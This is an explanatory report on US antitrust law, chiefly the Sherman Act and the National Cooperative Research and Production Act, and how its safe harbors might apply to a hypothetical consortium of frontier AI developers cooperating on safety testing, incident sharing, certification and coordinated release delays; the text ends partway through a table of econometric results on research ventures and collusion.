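# US antitrust safe harbors as models for a frontier AI safety consortium

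## Why might AI companies need antitrust protection to cooperate on safety?

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses. Its central federal statute, the *Sherman Act* of 1890, makes many agreements between competitors illegal, some of them regardless of their purpose. Congress has also passed narrower statutes that create safe harbors, which are legal rules that remove or limit antitrust risk for defined conduct. Three of these statutes could serve as models for AI. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and production, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act covers bodies that write technical standards, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers agreements that companies make with the government's approval.

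Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have reason to care about antitrust protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete hard, and some of their researchers have resigned, warning that the race crowds out safety work. Cooperation between the companies is one possible remedy, but there has been little so far. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, says worry about regulators may explain this limit (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

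In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt the companies need a waiver.

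### An imagined consortium

Whether cooperation needs protection depends on what the companies do together. Suppose that five competing frontier developers set up a safety consortium, a standing body through which they cooperate on safety. It has five activities:

1. The members test one another's models for dangerous capabilities and carry out safety research together.
2. The members tell one another about safety incidents, near misses and threats to their systems.
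3. The consortium publishes a safety standard and certifies the models that meet it.
4. The members agree to delay their own releases when a test reveals a danger that they have defined in advance.
5. The members jointly refuse to deal with a developer that falls short of the standard, and so block a fellow member or an outsider from the market.

Most of these forms of cooperation come from proposals that Felstead surveys; the joint refusal is the obvious way to enforce a standard. Joint testing resembles ordinary research cooperation, but an agreed delay and a joint refusal come close to what the Sherman Act was written to prohibit.

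### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so a violation requires both an agreement and a restraint.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate it, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. The legal risk arises when developers promise one another to wait. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies write and do, even without a signed contract. A coordinated pause is an agreement between AI developers to delay or stop training or release when a stated danger appears. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such a pause holds only if the members commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors, and that each of these features also gives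 a plaintiff good evidence of an agreement.

Courts have long read section 1 of the Sherman Act to prohibit only unreasonable restraints of trade, because every contract restrains someone. A supplier who promises a shipment to one buyer, for example, can no longer sell it to another. Courts use two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever their effects or reasons, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the defendants made the agreement. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, looking at the particular business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it. These cases are much slower and harder for plaintiffs to win. The rule of reason traces back to an English case of 1711, in which a man sold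 his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The court enforced the promise, even though it restrained trade, because it was limited in time and area and because few people would pay a fair price for a bakery without such a promise.

The distinction in that case still matters to AI developers. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restraint that supports a larger legitimate project, but a "naked" restraint, which has no such project to support, risks per se treatment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court will view a collective promise to slow capability development very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

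Two kinds of agreement deserve a closer look because the consortium's delay and its joint refusal resemble them.

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less. The law treats it much like price-fixing, because scarcity also raises prices. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. The Court instead applied the rule of reason in that case, because teams cannot produce a football season without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the television limits. AI developers would struggle to argue that they need such agreements to produce their models, since they routinely release them without one another's consent.

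Safety certification can become a group boycott, which is an agreement between competitors not to deal with another firm or to keep it out of a market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that the association's member utilities then would not supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a valid claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court confined per se treatment of boycotts mainly to groups that hold market power or control something a competitor needs in order to compete. A consortium of the five leading developers might well be such a group, depending on how much of the market its members held and whether an outsider could compete without their cooperation.

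### Who can sue, and what they can win

The Justice Department can enforce the Sherman Act by asking a court to stop an agreement or by prosecuting. A violation of section 1 is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, the department reserves criminal charges under section 1 for conduct that is illegal per se, so the choice of test also largely determines whether executives risk prison.

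The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate federal agency, enforces its own statute against "unfair methods of competition", which courts read to include anything that violates the Sherman Act. The FTC can order companies to stop but cannot prosecute them.

State attorneys general can also sue in federal court. Under the U.S. Code, a state that wins a suit on behalf of its residents recovers three times their total loss, plus its legal fees. States need not follow federal decisions about which cases to bring, so a friendly administration in Washington does not protect companies from these suits.

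For many companies, the largest worry is private lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation may sue and "shall recover threefold the damages by him sustained". A private plaintiff who wins a federal antitrust case therefore normally receives three times the loss proved, known as treble damages. The losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's attorney, but a company that defeats an antitrust claim ordinarily bears its own legal costs. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*, the federal government can also claim triple its loss when it is itself the victim, which would matter to developers that sell to federal agencies.

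Under joint liability, each participant in an illegal agreement is liable for all the damage, including the part that other participants' sales caused. Suppose customers prove that an agreement among five developers in the consortium caused them a loss of $100 million. Courts triple antitrust damages, so the customers may collect $300 million from any one of the five. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. If four members settle early for $10 million each, courts subtract the $40 million after tripling, and the fifth faces $260 million. A small member with a minor role thus has a strong reason to settle, or to stay out of the consortium.

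It is hard to judge how much danger antitrust suits pose to a safety consortium. Customers who had to wait three months for a model that had not yet been priced would find it harder to quantify their loss than customers who overpaid a price-fixing cartel, and plaintiffs who cannot prove a loss cannot collect treble damages. An outsider shut out of the market could make a more concrete case. But a company's lawyers could advise against joining even if they did not expect to lose. Felstead says the question for a developer's general counsel is whether the company wants years of litigation at all, with class actions to follow.

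### Why a safety motive is a weak defense

A court might punish competitors for cooperating even if they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. The main precedent for this concerns engineers who design bridges and buildings.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. In 1964 it adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Members could not give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers until the client had chosen one to negotiate with. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society did not set fees or a method of calculating them, but the federal government sued it over the rule in 1972.

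The society admitted the essential facts and defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that economical designs are harder and take longer to produce than wasteful ones, so engineers who had to compete on price would skimp on design work. Clients who hired the lowest bidder regardless of skill would then put the public in danger. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether these claims were true or whether price competition had ever led to unsafe work.

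In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule that the trial court should have considered the evidence. The Court refused. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it, so the argument that competition is itself dangerous falls outside the rule. He called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

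He also used the society's safety argument against it. The bidding ban could prevent shoddy work only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have left them; "if it had no such effect, it would not serve its intended purpose". The society's defense therefore amounted to an admission that the ban restrained price competition. An agreed delay of AI releases has the same weakness. It can protect people only by keeping products off the market, so when its members explain how it reduces risk, they also describe a restriction of output.

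The fact that engineering mistakes can kill people did not justify an exception either. The Supreme Court observed that cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to a repeal of the statute. The Court also upheld an order that barred the society from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding is unethical, and rejected the society's free-speech objection.

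Felstead thinks a court might look more kindly on a monitored AI pause that only a failed test can trigger, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. This argument has some force, since the Court trusted competition on the assumption that buyers weigh safety along with price, and buyers have little reason to weigh a stranger's safety. But a faulty bridge also endangers strangers, and the 1978 opinion expressly mentions harm "to the public at large". A better argument may be that the pause is narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered simple and complicated projects alike. In a footnote, the Court accepted that sellers may impose restraints for product safety, provided that these have no anticompetitive effect and are secondary to a real purpose of protecting the public. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed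 with the result but would not have suggested that every professional rule with an overall anticompetitive effect is illegal.

This leeway is of little use to an agreement meant only to cause delay. It is more useful for joint testing or the exchange of incident reports, which the members can defend without claiming that competition is bad. They can say that shared tests produce more reliable models and save five companies from each paying for the same experiments. A court applying the rule of reason will count those as benefits to competition.

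### What Congress can offer

The Supreme Court said the engineers' argument that their industry works better with less competition "is properly addressed to Congress". The opinion lists industries for which Congress had already made allowances, including farm cooperatives, insurance and newspapers. The society relied heavily on a law that required the government itself to choose engineers by much the same method as the society's, without price bids. The Court replied that this law did not even purport to exempt engineers from antitrust law. Government support for a practice therefore gives a defendant little protection unless Congress has explicitly exempted the practice by statute.

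A statute can offer five kinds of antitrust protection, which differ a good deal in strength, and Congress often combines several in one law.

The mildest protection is a guarantee of the rule of reason. Under the statute, courts cannot apply the per se rule to the conduct it describes, so a plaintiff has to prove actual harm to competition and the defendants can justify what they did. Since prosecutors limit criminal charges to per se offenses, the guarantee also removes most of the criminal risk. Plaintiffs can still sue, however, and a member that loses still owes treble damages. A safety consortium also could not defend its conduct by citing the catastrophe its members hope to avert, because *Professional Engineers* limits the rule of reason to effects on competition.

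A statute can also shift legal fees, letting a defendant who wins recover its costs from the plaintiff, typically when the claim was baseless or brought in bad faith. This discourages nuisance suits filed in the hope of a quick settlement. It does little to deter a plaintiff with a respectable argument, and it doesn't change what the members may legally do together.

Detrebling is a statutory limit that cuts what plaintiffs can recover from three times their loss to the loss itself, plus interest and costs. In the example above, the $300 million claim shrinks to a little over $100 million, which makes the case less valuable to class-action lawyers and less threatening to a board of directors. But the agreement can still be illegal, a court can still order the members to end it, and one member may still have to pay the whole amount.

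An affirmative defense is a protection that the defendant must raise and prove in court. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides one that can defeat a claim entirely, even for conduct that would otherwise be illegal per se, if the defendant proves that it met every condition in the statute. The plaintiff can still sue, and may be able to demand documents and testimony before any court rules on the defense. Consortium members therefore need records good enough to prove, perhaps years later, that they met those conditions. If they fail on one, they lose the defense and ordinary antitrust law applies.

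The strongest protection is a statutory exemption, which provides that defined conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. Felstead describes one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which an exchange of cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". Where an exemption clearly applies, a court can dismiss the case early, before the parties incur most of their legal costs. Plaintiffs will therefore argue that the conduct falls outside the definition. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a plaintiff who cannot challenge the exchange of threat reports will allege that the members also discussed release dates. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes, and a federal exemption that does not mention them may leave the members open to a second suit under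 state law.

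## What does the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protect, and on what conditions?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act combines the three mildest of these protections: a guarantee of the rule of reason, a rule on legal fees, and detrebling. It exempts nothing from antitrust law, so a venture that meets every condition can still lose a lawsuit. In return, the conditions are light. Companies need no government approval, and two of the three protections apply even if they never tell the government about their venture.

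### Why Congress passed it

Congress passed the law in 1984, when American manufacturers were losing ground to foreign competitors. Wright's 1986 article *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* reports that the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Japan's trade ministry could approve joint research between competitors and exempt it from the country's antimonopoly law. Supporters of the American bill argued that American companies avoided such projects because they feared treble damages. An assistant secretary of commerce told Congress that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive take the risk.

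There was little evidence that legal uncertainty held companies back from joint research. Justice Department officials testified that it did, but they could not name a venture that anyone had abandoned because of it. The department had never challenged a pure research venture, meaning one without side restrictions on its members. The best example was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Texas whose owners included Kodak and Boeing. A prominent plaintiffs' lawyer threatened its members with an antitrust suit, and its founders reported that other companies hesitated to join. The owners still invested $600 million. Several law professors objected that the courts already treated joint research leniently, but Congress paid them little attention. The first votes on the legislation were 417 to 0 in the House and 97 to 0 in the Senate.

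The original law, U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), covered research but almost no production. Congress added joint production nine years later, and President Clinton (1993), in *Statement on Joint Production Venture Legislation*, welcomed the bill as a way for companies to pool their resources and talents. In U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993), lawmakers found that antitrust law "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" useful cooperation, so they were mainly trying to reassure companies about things the law already allowed. A 2004 amendment extended the protections to standards development organizations.

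### What counts as a joint venture

All three protections depend on whether the companies' conduct fits the Act's definition of a joint venture. In everyday business a joint venture is usually a new company with several owners. The definition in U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) is much wider. It covers "any group of activities" by two or more persons, including an attempt to make a contract, as long as they act for one of these purposes:

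- (A) theoretical analysis, experiments, or the systematic study of phenomena or facts;
- (B) developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- (C) turning scientific or technical findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing experimental models, prototypes, equipment, materials and processes;
- (D) producing a product, process or service;
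- (E) testing connected with the venture's own production;
- (F) collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information;
- (G) any combination of the above.

Purposes (D) and (E), and the words "or production" in (F), date from 1993. The rest comes from the 1984 law.

The first three purposes range from pure science to development work that stops short of bringing a product to market. Under (C), competitors can build and demonstrate a prototype together. According to the conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the 1984 text, the Act did not protect joint activity whose sole purpose was to prepare a product for sale. Since 1993, companies that want to go further have been able to rely on (D), if the venture itself makes the product.

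Purpose (E) covers testing only if it is connected with production "by such venture". Two carmakers that build an engine together can test that engine under (E). If they want to jointly test engines that each builds separately, they have to show that the tests count as research under (A), (B) or (C).

Purpose (F) lets competitors exchange information without running experiments together. For example, two chemical companies could each study the same reaction in their own laboratories and compare results. The information must concern research or production, however, and the exclusions below limit what competitors may tell one another about their separate businesses.

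The members may also set up shared facilities, apply for patents and license their results. They do not have to publish anything or share it with outsiders, because Congress expressly allowed ventures to operate "on a protected and proprietary basis".

### What the definition leaves out

Competitors who meet every week about research may end up discussing other things. The negotiators in 1984 called this danger "spillover", and Congress responded by excluding three kinds of conduct from the definition. The current Act excludes eight.

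Two of the Act's exclusions concern information exchanged between competitors. The Act does not protect exchanges about "costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing, or distribution" unless the venture reasonably requires the information. The same test applies to information about what members produce outside the venture. For example, members who share the cost of a laboratory can tell one another what the equipment cost, but they would have difficulty showing that the laboratory needs their price lists for next year.

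The exclusion for marketing is stricter because members cannot save an agreement by showing that the venture reasonably requires it. It covers any agreement or conduct "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of any product, process or service by a member. The few exceptions allow members to distribute among themselves what the venture produces and to license or transfer the intellectual property it develops, or to market that property if the venture was formed before the 1993 amendments. Two chipmakers with a joint factory can therefore decide how many chips each receives, but an agreement on when each will start selling them falls outside the Act. "Provision" is broader than "sale", so the exclusion probably applies even if customers don't pay.

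Congress also excluded any agreement or conduct "allocating a market with a competitor", with no exceptions at all.

Members of a production venture can set the output of their joint factory, but an agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" any other production, including what members make on their own, falls outside the definition, again with no exception for reasonable need. A venture also cannot use existing facilities for its production unless it is making a new product or using a new technology. Without that condition, two steelmakers could pool their old mills, keep making the same steel and claim the Act's protection.

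The Act is somewhat more lenient about research outside the venture. It covers agreements that restrict or require a member's other research, or that control inventions from outside the venture, only if the members reasonably need them to stop someone from misusing confidential information. A member might promise, for example, that engineers who have seen a partner's trade secrets will not work on a rival project for a year. A promise by every member to stop its own research would be much harder to justify on this ground. Wright reported that the Justice Department would regard a commitment to give up all independent research as highly suspect.

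The last exclusion catches most other restrictions on what members do, separately or together, if the venture does not reasonably require them.

Ordinary antitrust law governs excluded conduct, so exclusion alone does not make it illegal. Price-fixing is illegal per se, but courts judge many other restrictions under the rule of reason. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak*, decided five years before Congress passed the Act, a federal appeals court held that agreements to develop technology jointly are not illegal per se. Members of a venture can therefore still defend an excluded restriction as a reasonable part of a legitimate project, though without the Act's help. Because Congress excluded particular activities rather than whole ventures, members should keep the Act's protection for the rest of their work even if one agreement is excluded.

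### The rule of reason applies automatically

Under section 4302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a court must judge the making or carrying out of a joint venture contract by its reasonableness, "taking into account all relevant factors affecting competition", and may not treat it as illegal per se. The rule applies to cases under the federal antitrust laws and similar state laws. Members do not have to file anything to benefit from it.

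What would a court look for? The 1984 conference report identified four dangers.

A research venture can harm competition if it has too many members. If most of the capable researchers in a field join a single project, they have less reason to hurry, because no rival is likely to beat them. Their mistakes also do more harm, because fewer people are trying another approach. William Baxter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, testified that a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the relevant research market was unlikely to harm competition. The conference report suggested a similar test: a venture would rarely be too large if four or five others of equal size remained possible. The negotiators also accepted that a whole industry might need to join when nothing smaller could do the work efficiently.

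A venture can also do harm by excluding competitors, particularly when they are too few or too small to form an efficient venture of their own. Large ventures may therefore be criticized both for including too many competitors and for excluding others. Another danger is that members will go on to coordinate prices and output, which they can make less likely by keeping their sales staff away from the venture. In 1985 the only four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps won the Justice Department's approval for joint research. They hired an independent contractor to run the project, appointed supervisors with no responsibility for prices or marketing, and agreed to keep records of meetings and telephone calls.

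The remaining danger is an agreement to slow innovation, which the conference report treated as highly anticompetitive. In *Berkey*, Kodak made secrecy agreements with two companies developing camera flash devices. One of them, General Electric, kept a desirable innovation off the market for two years to suit Kodak. Even under the rule of reason, the appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the parties had broken the law.

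In an earlier case, the major American carmakers had a joint program to develop devices that would reduce air pollution, which had an obvious public benefit. The federal government sued, alleging that the cooperation had slowed the work and that the companies had an incentive to delay because the devices would raise their costs without increasing car sales. The case ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, that prohibited the carmakers from conspiring to delay or obstruct the devices.

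The Act also does little to help companies defend a restriction on safety grounds. Courts must consider factors "affecting competition", which is the same limit the Supreme Court set in *Professional Engineers*. Soon after the Act passed, one commentator questioned whether courts could consider any benefits without a direct link to competition. Joint research that makes products safer at lower cost has such a link, but preventing a disaster may not.

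Because prosecutors charge only per se offenses, the guarantee also leaves members who stay within the definition with little reason to fear criminal prosecution. But Congress did not expressly forbid criminal cases, and the protection does not cover excluded conduct. Executives who use a research meeting to fix prices face the same prison terms as other price-fixers. The practical change for honest research ventures was probably small. Before 1984 the department had never brought criminal charges against participants in joint research, and Baxter told Congress he did not think any lawyer would seriously claim that the threat of prosecution had deterred a genuine venture.

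### When a losing plaintiff pays

A plaintiff who substantially wins an antitrust case against a joint venture recovers its legal costs from the defendants, much as in an ordinary antitrust case. Unlike ordinary antitrust law, the Act also lets a venture that substantially wins recover its own costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee, from a plaintiff whose claim or conduct in the case was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith".

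The House had voted for a tougher rule that would routinely have made the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. Congress dropped it because private plaintiffs help to enforce the antitrust laws, and those with honest claims might be afraid to sue if losing meant paying for several companies' lawyers. The final version follows the standard that the Supreme Court had adopted for employment discrimination cases. A court can also reduce an award if the winner wasted the other side's money during the case. According to the conference report, a separate fee rule covers suits that state attorneys general bring for their residents.

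This provision is also automatic. Members of a venture often have separate legal bills, so a plaintiff who brings a baseless claim may owe a large sum.

### Detrebling requires a filing

A venture must notify the government about itself to limit damages to the actual loss, plus interest and costs. The limit covers private claims and suits that states bring on behalf of residents. It also overrides state laws that allow larger awards for similar conduct, so a plaintiff cannot avoid it by suing under a state antitrust statute.

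The interest offsets a little of what plaintiffs lose when they cannot recover treble damages. It runs from the earliest date for which they can prove an injury until judgment, at the federal rate for unpaid court judgments, unless the court finds the award unjust. Plaintiffs who win treble damages seldom receive interest for that period.

The Act limits a plaintiff to actual rather than treble damages only if the claim results from conduct within the scope of the venture's notification and the plaintiff sued after the notification took effect. Work done before the notification takes effect can therefore qualify if nobody sues over it before then. The limit does not apply if the defendant's conduct violates a court or agency order that resulted from an earlier antitrust challenge to the same conduct.

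### How a venture files

The Act and the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a guide for companies, describe a procedure that takes a few weeks:

1. **The companies sign a written agreement.** This starts a period of 90 days in which they can file. They may use it to decide whether the protection is worth the publicity.
2. **One member files for the whole venture.** It sends a notification to the Justice Department and the FTC at the same time. The notification identifies all the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Production ventures must also disclose the nationality of each member and of anyone who controls a member. The guide asks for a draft of the public notice and the name of someone who can approve the final version.
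3. **The Justice Department prepares the public notice.** The members see it before publication. If they dislike what it will reveal, they can withdraw the notification, but they then lose the limit on damages.
4. **The notice appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.** The department has 30 days to publish it. The notice names the members and describes their planned work in general terms. Protection begins on the day of publication, or after 30 days if the department is late.
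5. **The venture reports changes.** It has 90 days to disclose that a member has joined or left. It must also file again if it wants protection for new kinds of work.

Wright, relying on the conference report, explained that if a venture fails to disclose a new member, every member loses the limit on damages when the 90 days run out. A consortium that often admits companies therefore needs someone to track this deadline. The paperwork is modest, since later filings only have to name the members that have joined or left.

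Members who fail to report new work keep their protection for the activities they have already disclosed and face treble damages only for the new work.

Members decide how much to disclose, but a description can be too vague to qualify. The conference report gave "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example. Members keep their protection despite a small technical omission if they made a good-faith effort to comply. A broad description protects more conduct than a narrow one, but a court will check whether it accurately described what the members did. Members may include more in the notification than will be made public, because the unpublished part is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies may disclose that part only in a court or agency proceeding, under an order that protects its confidentiality.

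The Justice Department's staff check that the notification identifies the members and their objectives, but publication does not mean they have approved the venture or certified it as lawful. If someone sues, the members can use the publication only to prove that they filed. The plaintiff cannot cite the agencies' handling of the notification as evidence of a violation.

### Extra conditions for production ventures

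When Congress extended the Act to joint production ventures in 1993, it attached two conditions to the limit on damages for those ventures. The principal production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Each member, and anyone who controls it, must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans no worse than its own citizens in such ventures.

The condition on facilities is more restrictive than the condition on nationality. Two American companies that build their joint factory in Taiwan will owe treble damages if they lose an antitrust case about its production. The nationality condition excludes few companies. The Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter of instructions for its staff, explains that a country's "law" includes its treaties with the United States, so most countries qualify.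 Control means the power to direct a company's management or policies, whether through shares, a contract or board seats.

Neither condition applies to ventures that only carry out research, so a foreign company can join one, and the laboratory can be anywhere. Congress attached the conditions only to the limit on damages, so a production venture that fails them keeps the other two protections.

### A worked example

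Suppose a customer sues five competitors over their joint venture and proves a loss of $200 million. The judgment comes four years after the injury, and simple interest accrues at 4 percent a year. The table shows what the customer would recover, excluding its legal fees, which the losing defendants pay in every case.

| What the venture did | Test the court applies | Damages | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
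| Filed, and the harmful conduct was within its notification | Rule of reason | $200 million | $32 million |
| Never filed, but the conduct fits the definition of a joint venture | Rule of reason | $600 million | Usually none |
| Filed, but the harm came from research that its notification did not cover | Rule of reason | $600 million | Usually none |
| Filed, but the members fixed prices | Per se rule | $600 million | Usually none |

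The first venture owes $232 million and the second owes $600 million, so notifying two agencies by letter saved the members $368 million. The letter did not affect whether they had broken the law. In the first three cases, the customer had to prove that the venture harmed competition overall, but in the fourth it had to prove only the agreement and its own loss.

Real cases may mix these categories. Suppose $150 million of the loss came from research within the notification and $50 million from research outside it. The limit applies to claims that result from conduct within the notification, so the court would presumably award $150 million for the first part and triple the second to $150 million. The total would be $300 million, plus interest on the first part. Both sides would therefore argue about which meeting or experiment caused which loss.

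The Act also leaves joint liability in place, so even the smallest member of the first venture may have to pay the whole $232 million.

### What the Act leaves untouched

Private plaintiffs can still ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops the venture or changes how it operates. For a venture that exists to do research, an injunction may be worse than damages. Competitors may also sue for reasons other than money. Wright cites Chrysler, which sued over a joint plan by General Motors and Toyota to build small cars in the United States. Chrysler settled in 1985 after winning some concessions, a day before it announced a similar venture with Mitsubishi.

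The Justice Department and the FTC can still take action against a venture, and filing may draw their attention. The Justice Department tells its staff to read each notification for signs of an antitrust problem and to consider opening a preliminary inquiry, although the public notice goes ahead either way. Wright expected the government to become the main challenger of research ventures because private plaintiffs now had less to gain.

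The limit on damages also appears to have a gap. It covers private claims, suits by states for their residents and claims under state law, but Congress did not mention the separate provision that lets the federal government sue for three times its own loss. A venture that harms a federal agency as a customer may therefore owe treble damages even if it filed on time.

Finally, creating a venture can itself raise a legal problem. The Clayton Act, another federal antitrust statute, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and courts had applied it to joint ventures before 1984. Wright thought they could continue to do so, judging each venture under the rule of reason. If the members would otherwise have competed in the same field of research, a plaintiff could challenge the venture's creation without waiting for it to produce anything.

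## Has the research-venture law encouraged cooperation, and has it sheltered collusion?

Companies registered hundreds of research ventures in the Act's first fifteen years, but nobody has shown how many they would have formed without it. Two econometric studies suggest that some ventures helped competitors collude, particularly when a company met many of its rivals through them. Neither observed collusion directly. Few court decisions seem to depend on the Act.

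### How many ventures have companies registered?

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, counted 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999, with 5,755 business members. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used filings from 1986 to 2001 and found that the number of new filings rose until 1993 and then fell. She reports 386 ventures lasting three years on average, so her stated sample of about 1,200 ventures probably counts each one once for every year it lasted.

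The fall after 1993 is surprising, because Congress extended the Act to joint production that year and should have attracted more filings.

These counts provide little evidence about whether the Act caused companies to cooperate. The register began with the Act, so there is no comparable count from before 1984. Some companies were already doing research together informally, and Sovinsky leaves out 1985 because many of that year's filings may have come from such projects. Companies also had other reasons to cooperate in those years. Managers increasingly accepted that their own laboratories could not do everything, and the federal government was promoting research partnerships with industry and universities.

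The register is also incomplete. A venture needs to file only if it wants the limit on damages, and small companies are less likely to file because they have less reason to expect an antitrust suit. Ventures do not report when they close, so the notices do not show how many are still active.

The filings show that a few large companies used the Act heavily. Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each belonged to more than 70 registered ventures, and Intel belonged to 20. These companies evidently thought the limit on damages was worth the effort of notifying two agencies, but the filings don't show whether they would have done less research together without it.

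### AI organizations that file

MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for AI systems, first notified the agencies in September 2020 and has regularly updated its list of members since. It filed one update on August 5, 2025, 81 days after the previous one and just inside the 90-day deadline for reporting new members. The Department of Justice published that update in the *Federal Register* on August 18 as *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025).

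The notice lists 23 new members and where each is based. Fifteen are individuals, and the rest include the University of Florida and a technology company in Bangalore. One company had left. The only information about the association's work is that its planned activity had not changed. A reader has to look up the original 2020 notice to find out what that activity is, and the Act requires only a general description there. A competitor or customer could not learn from the 2025 notice which systems the members had tested or what they had told one another.

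The Department of Justice published a later MLCommons notice on March 26, 2026, eight weeks after the association filed it. By then the department had missed its 30-day deadline, so the protection had already begun. The department also published a December 2024 notification from the AI Infrastructure Alliance, in which the alliance reported changes in its membership.

The Frontier Model Forum would be a closer precedent for a safety consortium. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed it in 2023. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through it. The Forum does not appear to have filed a notification under the law, although a notice under another name would be easy to miss. If it has not filed, its members do not have the law's limit on damages.

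### Why joint research might help rivals collude

Economists have identified several ways a research venture can make collusion easier, besides giving members a chance to discuss prices at meetings. A member that undercuts the others on price could be expelled and lose access to the shared laboratory. Sharing research can bring members' costs closer together, which makes it easier for them to agree on a price. Joining a venture can also signal that a company is willing to cooperate in other ways.

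Sovinsky cites other theoretical models with different results. In one, companies that develop a product jointly find it harder to sustain collusion. In another, limits on research ventures make little difference because companies can share technology through licenses. In a laboratory experiment by Sigrid Suetens, which both studies cite, however, cooperation on research made price collusion easier. Experiments can isolate cause and effect better than market data, but their participants do not have antitrust lawyers or risk prison for colluding.

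### Do members lose market share?

Duso and colleagues used market shares to look for collusion because companies' prices and costs are hard to observe. If a venture makes its members more efficient, they should sell more and take customers from outsiders. Members that collude should instead sell less to raise the price, and outsiders will expand, but not by enough to replace all the lost sales.

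Suppose the members as a group sell 50 units and outsiders sell another 50. The members secretly agree to cut their sales to 40, and the outsiders increase theirs to 55. Total sales fall from 100 to 95, the price rises, and the members' share drops from 50 to 42 percent. The members can still earn more than before because of the higher price.

A venture can of course do both. In the economists' model, members that collude will still sell more than before if their research saves enough money. Let *K* be the number of members, *p* the price before the venture, *c* each member's cost of making one more unit, and *c′* that cost after the research. If these costs do not vary with output, the members' combined sales rise only if

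*c* − *c′* > (*K* − 1)(*p* − *c*).

Three companies that sell at $100 and have costs of $90 would need to save more than $20 a unit, and five would need to save more than $40. A falling market share therefore suggests that collusion outweighed any gain in efficiency, but a rising share does not rule out collusion.

The economists matched 1,013 members of registered ventures to a database of listed companies and compared them with companies in the same industries that had not joined any venture. They separated ventures that included a member's direct competitors from those that did not. They also measured each company's network, the share of its competitors that it met through all its ventures. In 1999, for example, Chevron met at most five of its 31 competitors in any one venture, but nine across all its ventures.

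The table shows how Duso and colleagues estimated that membership changed a company's market share over three years.

| Type of membership | Average share of competitors met | Change in market share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | — | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Ventures without competitors | None | +3.4 |
| Ventures with competitors | 15% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Small network of competitors | 2% | +0.4 (not significant) |
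| Medium network of competitors | 9% | −0.9 (weakly significant) |
| Large network of competitors | 39% | −2.8 |

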